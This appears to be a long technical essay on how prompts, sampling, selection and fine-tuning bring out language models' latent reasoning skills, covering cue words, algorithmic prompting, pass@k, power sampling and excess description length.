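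Dividing by p(c | x) shows that forcing the cue can multiply the success rate on a problem by at most 1/p(c | x), which is about 7 when the probability is 0.14. A problem that the model never solves unaided therefore stays unsolved. In bits, the gain cannot exceed the cost. The gain from 42% to 78% is log₂(78/42), or 0.9 bits. (The sampling settings in these tests favoured likely tokens, and 28% of unaided answers already began with the cue. At that rate forcing it costs 1.8 bits, and the limit is a factor of 3.6.)

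The bit count measures how unlikely an opening is, not how useful it is. "Okay" without the blank line has a probability of about 0.000013 directly after the prompt. Forcing it takes 16 bits and gives 74.9%, no better than the version with the blank line, which takes fewer bits. Pairs of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary scored between 27% and 42%, so an opening doesn't help just by being unlikely.

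Spelling out good advice did not beat the cue either. Wang and colleagues generated openings with GEPA, a program in which a second language model proposes prompts and improves them using graded answers. For Olmo, it wrote "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which scored 67.0%. For Qwen, it wrote 64 tokens about structuring each step, identifying theorems and checking the result, which scored 79.3%, seven points below "Alright,". These were single runs, and a longer search might have done better, but GEPA had access to correct answers while the two-token search did not.

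### Longer answers or better ones

The cue lengthens Olmo's answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, and extra tokens mean extra computation. But the evidence suggests that length alone doesn't explain the cue's benefit. Some openings produced answers about twice as long as the cue's and still scored lower than using no cue. All ten random openings that Wang and colleagues tried also lengthened the answers. When they cut every answer off at the same number of tokens, the cue was ahead at limits of 1,000 tokens and above.

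The opening word also changes what the model writes. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of answers that began with "Okay" and in 5% of those that began with "To". Answers with the second, more textbook-like opening scored 56.7%.

The position of an inserted word also matters. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of an answer gave 69 to 71%, compared with 38% for no insertion. Inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph gave 23 to 30%, presumably because the earlier paragraphs had already established what kind of document this was and one word could not change that.

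### Making "chicken" a reasoning cue

"Okay" carries no information about mathematics, so its effect has to come from something the model learned about the word. A likely source is the documents of written-out reasoning in mid-training, the late stage of Olmo's base training. "Okay" opens 83% of those documents. To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere in a mid-training set of 10 billion tokens, then trained again from the same checkpoint with the documents in the same order.

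After training on the original data, the model scored 2.4% on MATH-500 when its answers opened with "Chicken". In one case it ignored a factorisation problem and made up a question about chicken nuggets. After training on the edited data, it scored 37.2% with the same opening, close to its 38.3% with "Okay". Both of these scores are low because the training was short. With the full 100 billion tokens, the score with "Chicken" reached 76.9%. In ordinary sentences, "chicken" still meant a bird or a meal.

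"Okay" kept working after the edit removed it, with almost the same effect on accuracy, probably because Olmo had already linked the word to reasoning in earlier training. But its probability after the blank line fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, so forcing it now takes 21 bits instead of 2.7. A person who forces a rare opening may therefore seem to contribute a lot when the model has only become less likely to produce it.

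In a second edit, Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay" in short question-and-answer documents. Accuracy fell to 0.2% because the model responded by inventing a new question, while accuracy with "Chicken" was still 40.1%.

They did the same with the 2022 phrase, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the data. The score for the instruction "Think duck duck goose", placed in the prompt with no fixed opening, rose from 6% to 17%. "Think step by step" scored 15% after the edit. The scores are too low to show much about well-trained models, but the comparison shows that an instruction can work without describing what to do. "Abrakadabra!" presumably failed in 2022 because no such training had tied it to worked solutions.

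Cues of this kind therefore depend on the training data, and for some models no one has found one that works. Llama 3.1's 8-billion-parameter base model scored 0.5% with the same prompt and at most 2.0% with any opening tested, mostly because it gave no readable answer. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematical text, writes out solutions even without a cue and gained only two or three points. The large effects in Olmo are probably due in good part to the reasoning documents its developers added to its training data.

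### A prompt that contains column addition

Adding 182 and 376 by hand starts from the right: 2 plus 6 is 8; 8 plus 7 is 15, which gives 5 and a carried 1; and 1 plus 3 plus the carried 1 is 5. The result is 558. A worked example that shows only the digits and the carried 1 leaves the rule unclear, because it fits both "carry when the sum exceeds 9" and "always carry from the second column".

In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) removed this ambiguity with a method they call algorithmic prompting, which they tested on a later version of Codex. Each step of an example states the sum, explains in words why there is or isn't a carry, and copies out the digits still to be added, so the model always works on the last digit and never has to count positions. Given three examples with answers of up to five digits, the model was nearly perfect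 on sums with answers of up to 19 digits, the length at which the prompt began to run out of space. With ordinary examples, looser chains of thought or instructions alone, accuracy fell as the numbers grew.

To test whether Codex was using the method in the prompt, Zhou and colleagues added errors to the method. When a few of the steps were wrong, accuracy dropped slightly. When every step contained the same kind of error, it dropped to almost zero. In Min and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, giving film reviews random labels hardly mattered. If the prompt had only reminded Codex of addition, Codex should have recovered the right procedure from its training. Instead it followed the faulty one, which shows that the procedure in these runs came from the prompt. Codex may still have learned column addition from its training data, since a model that knows a method can also imitate a wrong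 one.

The model still does part of the work. For multiplication, Zhou and colleagues first found that Codex could, unaided, multiply a single digit by a number of up to three digits. They then wrote a procedure that breaks larger problems into products of that size for Codex to compute. To write it, they had to know both the algorithm and the model's limits. Adding the method to prompts for word problems helped with hard calculations but made the model's general reasoning worse.

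### Stacking blocks

A procedure in the prompt is more useful if it also works on problems unlike the examples. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested for this in post-trained models using Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise in which a program rearranges blocks into a given stack, one move at a time. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the solution is to find the bottom block and add the others in order.

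Their prompts ranged from very general to very specific. The most general was "let's think step by step". The next gave an example that justifies each move, in a style that suits any planning problem. Then came an algorithm for all of Blocksworld, which takes every stack apart and rebuilds from the table, and finally one that only builds a stack from blocks already on the table. These are the percentages solved out of 261 problems of the simplest version:

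| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Justified moves, any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Algorithm for all of Blocksworld | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Algorithm for stacking from the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that worked reasoning helps only when the examples closely match the problem, and that models copy a pattern instead of learning an algorithm. The table supports only part of this, because the broad algorithm did nearly as well as the narrow one on both GPT-4 models and clearly better on Claude. So the models could transfer a procedure from general examples to a simpler kind of problem. The results depended on whether the prompt contained any procedure for Blocksworld.

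The stronger evidence is that accuracy collapsed as the goal stack grew towards 20 blocks. The examples showed stacks of only two or three, but the procedure is the same at any size, and a conventional planning program solves all of these problems. Accuracy also collapsed when GPT-4 Turbo had to join the last letters of a list of words. On long lists it produced the right letters in the wrong order or number, as if it had learned the form of an answer without the method for producing it.

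Stechly and colleagues also argue that an accumulation of small errors does not explain these failures. In a test with long bracketed sums, the models got all 118 possible single-digit calculations right when asked one at a time, but still failed on long expressions. However, solving a long expression also requires finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly, which the 118 questions do not test. The addition prompt for Codex handled this part of the work by having the model copy out the remaining digits at every step, which may be one reason the prompt extended to much longer problems.

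Corrupting the worked examples, as with Codex, helps show whether they start the reasoning or supply the method. On a task that follows a coin through a series of flips, GPT-4 Turbo scored 56% when it answered directly, barely better than guessing. It scored 98.9% with worked examples, 96.8% with examples containing wrong reasoning, and 95.7% with "let's think step by step" alone. The examples therefore served mainly as a cue to reason on this task, whereas in column addition the wrong steps ruined the result. The form of a prompt is thus a poor guide to what it contributes, and a prompter who writes out a full method may succeed when one sentence would have been enough.

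Other researchers blame the kind of method people demonstrate. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that a chain of thought runs in a straight line, while planning often means trying an option and backing out of it. Its example is the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Models given worked examples copied their style but often missed the solution, on this view because the examples left out the search, which is the hard part.

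GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are old models, and their failures don't show that current models would fail. Later models also need less prompting to start reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that the post-trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its reasoning mode on, scored 96.8% on MATH-500 with or without an "Okay" cue. But people who test planning still include some method in their prompts. The standing instruction in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) is to list candidates, check them and stop once the answer is settled. This is still advice on how to search, though it provides much less than an algorithm for Blocksworld would.

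### A fixed model that can run any program

How much of a skill can a prompt hold? In theory, all of it. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove that a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can compute anything that a computer can, provided it gets a suitable prompt. Written Γ for the transformer, φ for the function to compute and π_φ for the prompt, the result is that

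$$\Gamma(\pi_\varphi, x) = \varphi(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

once a simple program has translated the input and output. Γ is the same for every function, and π_φ is the same for every input to that function. The transformer cannot have memorised the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it is finite. Nor can the prompt be a list of answers, because it is finite too and the possible inputs may be endless.

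The proof works by putting a program in the prompt. Qiu and colleagues define a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Its instructions can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the digit at the current position, or halt. A program of ten instructions can flip every digit of a binary number of any length by repeatedly checking whether a digit remains, stepping onto it, flipping it, stepping past it and going back to the start. Qiu and colleagues then construct a transformer that carries out any such program given in the prompt. It writes down each action as it goes and uses this record to determine what is on the tapes.

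This written record is essential. Earlier theoretical work, which Qiu and colleagues cite, showed that transformers without intermediate steps cannot compute parity, that is, whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The coin task is a parity problem because the answer depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even, and GPT-4 Turbo went from near guessing to 96% on it once it wrote out its steps. The method is also reasonably fast, since a calculation that takes t steps on a standard theoretical computer needs on the order of t log t written steps.

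Qiu and colleagues proved the theorem for a transformer whose weights they designed by hand rather than trained, and they assumed that it calculates without rounding errors. A trained model that loses track of a tall stack of blocks is far from running arbitrary programs reliably. Whether even the ideal transformer has the abilities it displays is a separate question.

Still, the construction is at the opposite extreme from "Okay". The digit-flipping program has ten places, each with 45 possible instructions, so it takes about 55 bits to specify, compared with 7 for the cue. A program for a harder task would need many more bits. A phrase like "let's think step by step" could not replace the program, because this transformer's weights contain no method of flipping digits for the phrase to trigger.

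## What choosing among outputs adds

Wording, examples and methods all take effect before the model writes its answer. A prompter can also help afterwards by reading several outputs and keeping one. Readers usually see only the one the prompter kept, so they can easily miss this help.

### Poems read per poem kept

In 2020 a writer who made poetry with OpenAI's models estimated how many outputs it took to find one worth showing. It took a few hundred with the smallest version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. It took 50 to 100 with the largest version, and about five with GPT-3 once the prompt was right. The GPT-2 models had extra training on poems and GPT-3 had none, so the comparison probably understates GPT-3's improvement. The estimates come from one person and depend on that person's taste, but the differences are large.

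Finding one good poem in five takes log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits of selection, while finding one in 50 to 100, as with GPT-2, takes 5.6 to 6.6 bits. Two poems could look equally good even though the person who picked the GPT-2 poem contributed 3 or 4 more bits of selection. A collection of samples is therefore weak evidence about a model unless its compiler reports how many outputs they threw away.

In September 2020 the Guardian published an essay under the headline *A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?* According to a note below the essay, GPT-3 produced eight essays and editors took the best parts of each, cutting and rearranging lines and paragraphs. The Guardian also wrote the instructions and the opening sentences. The newspaper said the editing took less time than it does for many human opinion pieces.

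Picking one of the eight essays whole would have supplied at most 3 bits of information, but splicing can supply far more. If an editor fills ten slots in an essay, each with one of eight candidate paragraphs, the choices can supply up to 30 bits, and ordering the ten paragraphs can add up to about 22 more. The editors were partly responsible for the order of the argument, although GPT-3 wrote nearly all the sentences.

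### The most that a choice can add

The simplest form of selection is best-of-N, in which a person or program draws N outputs and keeps the one it ranks highest. An output with probability p on one draw has probability at most Np of appearing among N draws. Best-of-N can therefore make an output at most N times as likely, a bound that *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses in its proofs. The choice supplies at most log₂ N bits.

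The average effect is smaller. Give each possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that the chooser likes less. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ, so its probability density at u is N uᴺ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

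$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du \;=\; \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula uses the natural logarithm, so the result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is exact if the chooser never has to break a tie, and otherwise gives an upper bound.

Choosing the best of 5 outputs moves the distribution by 0.81 nats (1.2 bits), compared with a ceiling of 2.3 bits. Choosing the best of 100 moves it by 3.62 nats (5.2 bits), compared with a ceiling of 6.6 bits. Only an output at the top rank, 1.0, reaches the ceiling, and the best of five lands at rank 0.83 on average. Reading twenty times as many outputs adds only about four bits, which is a small gain for the extra reading when two typed labels may add as much.

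Whether the outputs get better depends on the chooser, so neither figure shows it. If the chooser recognises every correct answer, the probability of ending up with a wrong answer falls exponentially as N grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that this probability can fall much more slowly with an imperfect scoring program. If wrong answers dominate among the very highest-scoring outputs, drawing more samples eventually makes the result worse.

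### A right answer somewhere in a hundred

Pass@k assumes a perfect chooser. If one sample is correct with probability p, then k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.02 and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In practice testers draw a larger number n of samples once, count the c correct ones, and work out the probability that k samples picked from the n would include at least one of them:

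$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Despite the model's score of 87%, a user who takes one answer from it will be right only 2% of the time. Reaching the higher figure requires someone who can recognise the two or so good answers in a hundred. For programming problems, a set of tests can do this, but someone has to write them. For benchmark mathematics, the checker is an answer key, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 therefore shows that the model can produce a correct answer, but not that it can identify which answer is correct.

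Averaging over problems complicates this further. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any try, while the other always solves half the problems and never the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten tries the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%.

### Base models overtake their trained versions

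*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning ability or makes existing successes more frequent. For mathematics, it compared base models with versions trained directly from them, using the same zero-shot prompt for both. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds.

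The table shows Qwen2.5-7B as training went on. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad-level problems, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 training steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 training steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

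The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems.

The results are stronger evidence that training adds no newly solved problems than that it reduces the number solved. On MATH-500 at k = 256, the trained models scored within a point of the base model, some above it and some below. On Omni-MATH, models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored a fraction of a point above the base model. The clearest drop below the base model came after the longest training.

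Other researchers have found the same crossing. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3's 4-billion-weight base model on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but pass@256 was 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small base model got wrong when it always took the most likely token and got right after training. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29.

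Zhang and colleagues also built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer except where the two models' first choices for the next token differ. At those points, about 4% of tokens, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. It nearly matched the trained model's pass@1 and reached 67.5% at k = 256, clearly above the trained model and probably above the base model. So a trained model's choices can help more than its own score at large k suggests.

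Other evidence counts against the claim that training adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the average hid the gain. (A model that fails 256 times could still have a success rate of up to about 1%, so these solutions may have been rare rather than absent.) *INFUSER* (2026) describes a training method that kept a Qwen3 model above its base on four mathematics tests at every k up to 128, though the base overtook it at k = 4 on a general reasoning test. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes another reply to a project called ProRL, which is that the earlier training runs were too short and too narrow for the models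 to discover anything new.

### Lucky guesses and cancelling errors

At large k, a model can also get credit for guessing. Dragoi and colleagues describe a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Their post-trained starting model "solved" every problem when given 8,192 tries, but a program that picked one of the 30 values at random would reach a pass@100 of 97%.

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 samples per AIME problem, and 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Picking one of 1,024 outputs can supply 10 bits of information, and a number from 0 to 999 contains just under 10, so in principle the entire answer could come from the answer key used to pick the output. Language models do not guess uniformly, so this calculation shows only that guessing could matter, not how much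 it did.

Dragoi and colleagues propose counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its tries. On problems unlike those in training, their starting model solved 14.9% in at least a fifth of its tries, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. Reinforcement learning with the standard algorithm raised these figures substantially, to 22.7% and 12.0%.

Another complaint is that a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a sample as a success only if a second language model also judged its reasoning correct. They compared Qwen2.5's 32-billion-weight base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of samples per problem up to 1,024. The two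 models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 23, because the base model could already solve those problems with sound reasoning within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on a test with many physics questions. The judge had only 8 billion weights and could have misjudged long solutions, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its verdicts by hand.

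Yue and colleagues had anticipated both objections. They removed 12 AIME problems that looked easy to guess and saw a similar pattern on the other 18. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. On the school-level set GSM8K, the base model had one for 24 of 25 problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The crossing also appeared in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing, but those experiments started from post-trained models.

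It can be hard to decide whether a solution is sound. Yue and colleagues print one base-model solution, picked from 2,048 samples, as a correct example. The problem gives the numbers of people in a town who own various things and asks how many own all four. After two failed attempts, the solution reaches a valid equation that requires subtracting 905 from 2,024, but arithmetic errors turn these numbers into 805 and 1,924. Both are 100 too small, so the difference is still 1,119 and the final answer of 73 is right. A strict judge would reject the solution for the two errors, while a lenient one might accept it because the method is valid.

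### Letting the outputs vote

Some methods choose among outputs without an answer key or a human reader. Majority voting samples several worked solutions and keeps the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites the best-known early result, in which a vote over 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Majority voting can pick the right answer even when most of a model's samples are wrong. Suppose that 30% of the samples give the right answer and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets about 7% of the votes, so the right one wins easily. But if 40% of the samples give the same wrong answer, drawing more samples only makes that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that, for small models, voting lowered accuracy on most of the hard science problems tested.

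The voting rule is the same for every question and contains no information about any particular answer, so any gain from voting must come from the model's own distribution. The gain from pass@1 to pass@k, by contrast, depends on someone who already knows the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' results, averaged over four years of AIME problems, the base model was right 10.0% of the time with one sample and 16.7% with a vote over 16. At least one of the 16 samples was right for 30.0% of the problems, so voting achieved about a third of the gain that selecting with an answer key would have.

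Part of the remainder may be impossible to recover. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) considers a model that either knows an answer or guesses. If it knows 40% of the answers on a test with four options per question and guesses the rest, it will score 55%, and 27% of its correct answers will be lucky guesses. No signal from the model's own outputs can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, because the model produces both in the same way.

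### Sampling whole answers by their probability

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the base model's own probabilities as the judge. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw whole answers from a sharpened version of the model's distribution:

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary model. Karan and Du use α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

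A common shortcut, low-temperature sampling, applies the same power to each next token separately. The two methods can give different results, as a variation on Karan and Du's example shows. Suppose the possible outputs are "ab" with probability 0.4 and "ba" and "bb" with 0.3 each. At low temperature, the first token is usually "b", because 0.6⁴ is much larger than 0.4⁴, and "ab" comes out only 16% of the time. Power sampling produces "ab" 61% of the time, because it gives "ab" a weight of 0.4⁴ and the two outputs starting with "b" a combined weight of only 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴. It favours a first token that leads to one very probable answer over one that leads to several less probable answers.

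Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a standard technique, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It replaces the old text y with the new text y′ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y' \mid x)^\alpha \, q(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)^\alpha \, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

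where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ as a rewrite of y. The sum cancels out of this ratio. After ten such attempts, the program moves on to the next block. On MATH-500 the whole process generates almost nine times as many tokens as writing one answer normally.

Karan and Du compared this with a reinforcement-learning run on mathematics problems. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions that require expert knowledge. Scores are percentages.

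| Base model | Test | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

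Power sampling comes close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beats it in programming, which the training did not cover. The base models evidently gave their better answers higher probability, and a fixed rule was enough to find many of them. But in every row, low temperature alone accounts for more than half of power sampling's gain, and it requires no extra computation.

Later tests were less favourable. Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with a baseline that already used a lower temperature. Power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 for three base models, but still scored roughly 8 to 12 points below reinforcement learning. On AIME it gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) notes that power sampling favours shorter answers because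 they tend to have higher total probability. It also found that sharpening helps only when the base model is already fairly good at the task. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), sharpening the weights in a vote over eight samples did worse than a plain vote in all six mathematics and physics settings, by 2 to 18 points. An answer's probability is useful for judging whether it is correct, but unreliable on hard problems.

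### Answers that sampling rarely or never reaches

A model can give the correct answer a high probability without ranking it first. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving high probability to the correct answer, Olympia. For Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model on general-knowledge questions, a token matching the correct answer was the most probable one for 17.2% of questions and among the five most probable for 57.9%.

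The higher figure overstates what the model knows. Tao and colleagues counted a match if a token shared three consecutive letters with the answer, so "the" would count as a match for "Netherlands". Someone would also have to know which of the five tokens was right. In a stricter test, they blocked the response "unsure", which their prompt had allowed. Accuracy on questions about well-known subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for the same model and from 11.2% to 23.0% for the 70-billion-weight version. The models could give these additional correct answers but had not done so when they were allowed to decline.

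Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that sampling misses altogether. They put about 1,700 questions to three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion weights and drew 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether a proposed answer is correct from the model's internal activity as it processes the question and answer. The probe's training questions shared no people or things with the test questions, so it could not have learned the tested facts from them.

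For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues then added the correct answer to the list by hand. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, even though the model had never produced it. For example, the Volvo B58 is a bus, but when asked who makes it, Gemma 2 usually answered BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. It never produced the full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first.

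On average, the models were right 21.2% of the time when they always took the likeliest token and 22.0% with a vote over the 1,000 samples. Letting the probe choose among the samples raised accuracy to 23.7%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 44.3%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answers to the probe's options, it scored 32.0%. So for some questions, the probe could recognise a correct answer that the models had failed to produce.

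A model may not "know" an answer that only a separately trained classifier can pick out. Recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and when the list has only a few different wrong answers, the classifier will sometimes rank the right one first by luck. After a thousand failures, an answer's probability under that prompt is probably below 0.3%, but the answer isn't necessarily impossible. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so a different prompt might have produced some of the missing answers.

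## Telling a skill brought out from a skill taught

Gekhman and colleagues had to train a classifier before it could pick out "Volvo Buses". Many latent skills likewise appear only after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. But fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills. If a model fails almost every problem before fine-tuning and solves most of them afterwards, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the skill was hidden or absent at the start.

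Most attempts to distinguish elicitation from teaching rely on how much information it takes to produce the skill. A skill that a model already has should take few bits to bring out, just as a pianist needs only the title of a piece she knows but the whole score of one she has never heard. The hard part is counting the bits that training puts into a model, because a long training file may contain little that the model could not already predict.

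### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to count them. It starts from the loss on an example, which is −log₂ p bits if the model gives the correct answer probability p. Write ℓᵢ for the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n for the number of training examples, and L_test for the finished model's average loss on new examples. The excess description length, or EDL, is

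$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}$$

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story. Alice has a set of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on every detail of the training method. Alice wants Bob to end up with the same trained model she has, without sending him billions of weights.

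Alice sends the answers one at a time, using a code that gives shorter messages to answers the current model assigns higher probability, so each answer takes as many bits as its loss. After each answer, she and Bob train their copies of the model on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical and usually predict the next answer a little better. By the end, Alice has sent Σℓᵢ bits. Bob can then make further passes over the same answers without another message.

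Some of those bits did nothing to improve the model. Even a well-trained model predicts some answers poorly, so Alice would have had to send some bits even if Bob had started with the finished model. The term n·L_test estimates that number. Subtracting it leaves the bits that the model absorbed in a form that helps with new examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trains on four examples with losses of 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, and ends with a test loss of 0.1 bits. Alice sends 1.5 bits in total. She would have needed 0.4 bits even with the trained model, so the EDL is 1.1 bits, about enough to answer one yes-or-no question about what the task is.

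Suppose another model trains on a hundred examples, with losses that fall evenly from 3.3 bits to 0.5, and ends with a test loss of 0.5. The average training loss is 1.9 bits, so Alice sends 190 bits. Subtracting 50 leaves an EDL of about 140. Guessing blindly among ten digits would give a loss of 3.3 bits, so this model seems to have started without any of the skill.

A low EDL suggests elicitation only when the model also improves a lot. If someone assigns the answers at random, for example, Alice has to send many bits, but the finished model predicts new answers no better than before, and the EDL is about zero.

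EDL also depends on the training method. Suppose a different method makes the first model learn more slowly, with losses of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 bits, and the model then makes extra passes over the examples until it reaches the same test loss of 0.1. Its EDL is now 2.4 bits, more than twice as high, although the starting model, the examples and the final loss are the same. Donoway and colleagues reply that training methods do differ in how efficiently they use data. But because EDL measures the model and the training method together, small differences in it can't show whether a skill was already there.

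### How returns change with more examples

The way EDL grows with the number of examples is more informative than a single total. Donoway and colleagues illustrate teaching with a task made of K separate facts, where a model must see each fact once to learn it. Let each learned fact save 1 bit on any question about it. After n random examples, a share of about e^(−n/K) of the facts is still unseen. Alice has paid an extra bit for the first appearance of each of the others, and the test loss still includes a bit for every question about an unseen fact. Therefore

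$$\text{EDL} \approx K\left(1 - e^{-n/K}\right) - n\,e^{-n/K}$$

With 100 facts, ten examples give an EDL of about 0.5 bits, or 0.05 bits per example. EDL per example peaks at 0.30 bits with 179 examples (53 bits in total) and falls to 0.10 bits with 1,000 examples (100 bits in total). It rises at first because knowing ten facts out of a hundred barely helps on new questions. For a latent skill, EDL per example should fall from the start, since the first examples identify the task and later ones mostly repeat the same information.

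One example can sometimes be enough to identify the task. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single answer shows which kind the trainer wants. For instance, a model might assign equal probability to eight rules, only one of which gives "yes" to a certain question. If the correct answer is "yes", it had a probability of 1/8, so it carries 3 bits of information and leaves one rule. If the rules had split evenly between "yes" and "no", the same answer would have carried 1 bit and left four rules.

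*Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested these predictions on several model families, using tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information.

In the most useful control experiment, Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. They report that this cut the information the model needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the returns from increasing to diminishing. When they shuffled the answers at random, EDL dropped to nearly zero, as it should. This is good evidence that prior knowledge reduces the information a model needs to learn a task, at least for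 skills as well defined as multiplication.

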